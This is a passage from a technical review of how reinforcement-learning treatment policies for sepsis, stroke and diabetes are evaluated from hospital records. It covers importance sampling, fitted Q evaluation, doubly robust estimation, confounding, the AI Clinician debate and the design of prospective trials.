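Counting the non-zero weights can still overstate the evidence, because a few large weights may dominate. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

A hundred stays with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 100, while three stays with weights of 100, 1 and 1 have an ESS of 1.04. With those three stays, weighted importance sampling would estimate survival at 2% if the heavily weighted patient died and the other two survived, and at 98% if the outcomes were reversed.

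Policies that sometimes choose differently in the same state lose fewer stays, which is partly why Gottesman and colleagues recommend them, but they don't remove the problem. In the example with 100 patients, one decision reduces the ESS to 64. If every decision in a stay reduced it by the same factor, 3,855 stays of 13 decisions each would have an ESS of about 12.

Gottesman and colleagues also advise evaluating only policies that stay close to what clinicians do. This makes the estimate more trustworthy but limits how much the policy can improve on current care. The number of policies a study tries also matters. When estimates are this noisy, the best of the many thousands that Roggeveen and colleagues compared probably scored highest partly by luck.

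### Predicting the return with fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids the weights. Researchers fix the policy and train a network on recorded steps until, on average,

Q(s, a) = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

where the sum covers the treatments a′ that the policy might choose next. The policy's estimated value is the average of Σ π(a | s₀) Q(s₀, a) over the patients' starting states. Every recorded step contributes, even if the clinician later departed from the policy. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) therefore describes FQE as more stable than importance sampling when a policy differs greatly from clinicians' practice.

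Like CAIRL's transition model, FQE extrapolates where the records have gaps. If a policy withholds a vasopressor at a blood pressure of 40, where clinicians always gave it, the network's Q-value for that decision is extrapolated without data, and it also affects the value of every earlier state that leads there. Importance sampling would at least reveal the gap through a tiny ESS.

Even so, FQE is much safer than reporting the Q-values from the policy's own training. Training repeatedly selects the treatment with the highest estimated Q, so it favours treatments whose estimates are too high by chance. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared the two approaches in about 450 training runs on stroke records. The estimates from training were 5 to 131 times as large as those from FQE.

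The way researchers prepare the data can also make FQE inaccurate. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, trained insulin policies for simulated patients with diabetes, which let them measure the policies' true performance. When they averaged the records into blocks of two or four hours, FQE predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the simulated clinician's, but the policies matched that clinician or did worse. FQE was reasonably accurate on the original, irregularly timed data.

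Frost and colleagues also found a likely cause in real MIMIC-IV records. More than 70% of the insulin changes that followed an abnormal glucose reading fell into the same time block as the reading. Their method pairs each action with measurements from the previous block, so the high glucose reading that prompted a dose appeared to come after the dose. CAIRL also uses two-hour blocks. The size of the effect in intensive care is uncertain, because decisions in the simulator came at random times, while clinicians act faster when a patient deteriorates.

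### Combining the two methods

Doubly robust estimation starts with a prediction like FQE's and uses the recorded outcomes to correct it. Working backwards from the end of a stay, it calculates

V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × [rₜ + γV_DR(t + 1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here Q̂ is the predicted action value, V̂ is its average under the new policy, and ρₜ is π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_E(aₜ | sₜ) for that single decision. The bracket contains the prediction error.

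If the model wrongly predicts 80% survival with the drug and 70% without it for the 100 patients in the earlier example, V̂ is 75% for a policy that gives the drug half the time. The predictions are 5 points too high for the treated patients and 20 points too high for the untreated ones. After weighting, each group counts for half, so the average correction is −12.5 points and the estimate is 62.5%, which is correct. If the model had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero and the estimate would still have been correct. The method is called "doubly" robust because only the model or the weights must be correct, not both.

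For a deterministic policy, however, ρ becomes zero at the first disagreement, and everything after that point drops out. With 74% agreement, about 60% of stays would have dropped out by the third decision. Most of the estimate would then come from the model's predictions, with little data to correct them.

Gottesman and colleagues calculated that the clinicians' policy had a value of about 30, and that a policy under which nobody died would have a value of about 50 at the average length of stay. Their model estimated the learned policy's value at between 50 and 70. The doubly robust estimate was lower but still somewhat optimistic, and it put the learned policy above the clinicians' policy. The apparent advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without a model.

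*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses both doubly robust estimation and FQE, caps extreme weights, and repeats the calculation without the cap. For each policy, it trains three new FQE networks, separate from the one that helped choose treatments. Capping can bias the estimate. In the example above, lowering the weight of 2.5 to 2 would reduce the importance sampling estimate from 62.5% to 57.5%. The two estimators use the same records and treatment probabilities, so both could be wrong in the same way.

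### Scoring a policy by its own reward

All three methods estimate a return, which depends on the reward researchers choose. If they use the reward the policy was trained on, a high score is almost guaranteed. For example, a policy trained to keep mean pressure near 75 will score well on a reward for doing so, whether or not patients benefit. Roggeveen and colleagues rescored their ventilator policies under other weightings to guard against this.

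With IRL, a large gain over clinicians on the learned reward should raise doubts, because the method assumes that clinicians were already nearly optimal for that reward. Some gain is still possible, because a policy that always picks the best treatment avoids the clinicians' random variation. In the earlier vasopressor example, this gain was 0.28 per decision. A much larger apparent gain suggests that the reward doesn't describe the clinicians well or that the evaluation is wrong.

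In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used Bayesian IRL to assign weights to changes in several measurements from 14,012 MIMIC-III patients. Their best reward combined mean pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time. They estimated mortality at 11.3% under the resulting policy and 14.5% under the clinicians. Readers may take this estimated difference as proof that an IRL reward saves lives.

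Yu and Huang estimated the 11.3% indirectly. They first plotted mortality against Q for the clinicians' decisions and found that patients with a higher Q died less often. They then calculated the learned policy's return by doubly robust estimation and read the matching mortality off the curve. But the curve mostly reflects prognosis, because patients with poor measurements have a low Q and often die whatever treatment they receive. A treatment that improved lactate readings without helping patients would raise the return and so lower the estimated mortality.

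Yu and Huang trained policies on seven different rewards but do not state which reward they used to calculate the returns. If they scored each policy on its own reward, the returns are not comparable. If they scored all of them on one reward, the policy trained on it had an advantage. The learned policies used about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians, and the data were in hourly steps, so very few stays could have matched a policy for long. Yu and Huang give a 95% interval of ±0.4 points for the 11.3% but no effective sample size.

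### Why real deaths do not settle the question

Researchers can avoid circular scoring by using an outcome that played no part in training, such as death in hospital, but they still have to work out whether the treatment caused the difference in outcomes. When Gottesman and colleagues scored policies by survival, one of their estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. This policy matched only the stays of patients who had received neither treatment, and most of them had never been very ill. Large weights on the severely ill patients who went untreated would in principle correct for this, but there were hardly any such patients.

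Hidden confounding is a problem for any outcome. In the earlier example of patients with mottled skin, even doubly robust estimation would make the vasopressor look harmful, because both of its parts would share the error. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), clinicians in the MIMIC-III sepsis data probably used information missing from the database.

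Rhee's stroke study shows how an objective outcome can mislead even when the records include the severity of the patient's condition. The reward was based on disability three months after the stroke, using data from 44,894 patients. FQE estimated that the learned policy was slightly better than the physicians, by 0.0069 (p = 0.048), or by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when the reward included a penalty for early deterioration. Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment and subtracted the prediction from the reward. The estimated gains fell to 0.0033 (p = 0.13) without the penalty and 0.0025 (p = 0.29) with the penalty adjusted in the same way.

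With a perfect evaluation, subtracting this prediction would not have changed the gap between two fixed policies. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition on arrival, so it lowers the value of both policies equally, much as a shaping term does. The smaller gap suggests that FQE had attributed to the learned policy some of the difference between mild and severe strokes. Chance may also have contributed, since the 95% interval for the first estimate ran from 0.0001 to 0.014 and included both later estimates.

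Rhee had also run a standard sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to account for the result. The larger gain passed easily, but this analysis covers only factors missing from the data. The problem here was that the model had badly handled information about severity that was in the data. Intensive care researchers could use the same subtraction as an easy check on their own estimates.

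### The AI Clinician debate

These problems were already known when the AI Clinician appeared in 2018. Its designers used weighted importance sampling to argue that its policy was better than the clinicians', and they tested it on records from other American hospitals. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's advice.

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's designers, had warned about that second kind of evidence a few months earlier. They plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose a policy recommended. For their learned policy, the graph was U-shaped, and mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed. But they found similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

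The cause was the way researchers group doses. Most of the levels are tiny compared with the highest one, so the difference between the given and recommended doses is usually close to the given dose. The curve therefore reflects little more than the fact that sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues published a critique questioning whether the AI Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues responded to interest in their system by giving further details of the method, and maintained that the system could make useful recommendations. In 2023, Yu and Huang described the soundness of such evaluations as still debated.

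One of the designers also helped to develop a test that compares doses with consultants' judgements. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, showed ten patients' records to three intensive care consultants and asked each for a dose and a range of uncertainty. The AI Clinician's vasopressor dose was outside all three consultants' ranges 23% of the time, compared with 3% for both the original clinicians' doses and a newer model that took account of the patient's history. These percentages suggest about 30 decisions, with seven such doses from the AI Clinician and one from each of the others, so this was only a pilot. It didn't measure outcomes, and a dose outside all three ranges might still be a good one. But it identified a specific disagreement that someone could investigate, which an estimated return does not.

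Luo and colleagues later ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset and found that the ranking of algorithms depended on the evaluation measure and on how they defined states and rewards. In some cases, a random policy beat reinforcement learning.

Luo's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), develops this into a more systematic comparison. It standardises the sepsis rewards, using the final outcome, SOFA and an early-warning score as alternatives, and applies several estimators to distinct groups of patients. It also recommends comparing every learned policy with supervised learning and with simple rules. The AIRL studies would benefit from the same approach. If an estimator ranks a policy of never treating, or of always giving the maximum dose, above the clinicians, researchers have good reason to distrust its ranking of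 a learned policy too.

### Policies that copy the withdrawal of care

A policy can also score well by imitating decisions that were never meant to help the patient recover. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, staff may stop the vasopressor while lactate is still rising. In the records, this looks like a decision to give less treatment to a sicker patient. Ren and Liao call imitating such decisions "toxic mimicry" in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, presented at the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) annual symposium in November 2026.

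MedDT and HCT-RL are two policies trained on MIMIC-III sepsis records. MedDT is trained to imitate clinicians and takes their earlier doses as an input. HCT-RL takes only the patient's condition as input and combines imitation with reinforcement learning. MedDT predicted clinicians' doses much more accurately and scored slightly higher on fitted Q evaluation (FQE), 65.29 against 63.43.

Ren and Liao then raised only the lactate values in the test patients' records and observed how the recommended doses changed. Guidelines suggest that treatment should increase. HCT-RL's doses rose by about 10%, while MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate before partly recovering. FQE did not reveal this problem, and if anything its estimates favoured MedDT.

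The explanation is plausible but unproven. Ren and Liao had no labels showing which patients received comfort care, so they could not retrain MedDT without them to see whether the fault disappeared. Their test also creates unusual patients by making lactate very high without changing blood pressure or earlier doses. A policy that passes the test may still be harmful, as Ren and Liao acknowledge, because giving more drug at higher lactate is only one feature of good care.

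The same records could mislead IRL. Clinicians who withdraw a vasopressor from a dying patient aim for the patient's comfort, which is not among the measurements in iAIRL and CAIRL. A reward fitted to those decisions might instead make high lactate seem acceptable. This could partly explain why the linear CAIRL reward gives higher values to high lactate, although nobody has tested that. Researchers could apply Ren and Liao's test to any policy trained on a learned reward, since the test requires only the policy and some patient records.

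### Other hospitals and new patients

Testing a policy on another hospital's records can show whether it depends on one unit's patients or practices. Such a test is weaker evidence about whether the policy works, because the same confounding can produce the same apparent benefit in every hospital. Choi, Oh and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, trained a policy on 16,744 admissions and tested it on separate datasets. Rhee lists this study among those that claim large improvements over physicians, in this case ten percentage points, without confirming them by FQE.

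Moving a model to a different setting within a hospital can matter as much as moving it to a different hospital. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the AI Clinician in the emergency department, where much of the crucial early treatment happens. They question whether the data that staff collect there are adequate for such a model.

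Ren and Liao trained their policies on MIMIC-III and tested them on MIMIC-IV, but this test is only partly external because both databases come from the same Boston hospital and overlap in the years they cover. The two AIRL studies of low blood pressure used only MIMIC-III. Researchers could test this work at a second hospital in two ways. They could apply the finished policy there, or they could keep only the reward, train a new policy on local records and see whether it suits local patients. The second test comes closer to the original argument for IRL, that goals carry over to new situations better than rules do.

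Only a prospective study, which follows new patients after the policy is fixed, can avoid relying on old treatment decisions altogether. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of reinforcement learning from fixed records, published between 2016 and 2026. Three included a prospective human trial of their models, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation. No one seems to have published a prospective test of a treatment policy trained on an IRL reward. Yu and Huang left clinical application to future work.

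Even a good policy might not change care much if clinicians are free to ignore it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment using written sepsis cases, with possible treatments rated by experts. According to the abstract for the AMIA symposium, 228 critical care physicians each made decisions on six cases. The AI information moved their choices towards its advice but did not significantly change the quality of their decisions. Physicians found it easier to improve on poor advice when it was given directly and with fewer options. A trial would therefore have to measure the effect of showing clinicians the policy's advice, which may be much smaller than the effect of always following it.

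A trial of the learned policy would need about 1,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in mortality that Yu and Huang estimated, from 14.5% to 11.3%. If clinicians followed the policy's advice only half the time and the benefit halved as a result, the trial would need about 7,200 patients in each group.
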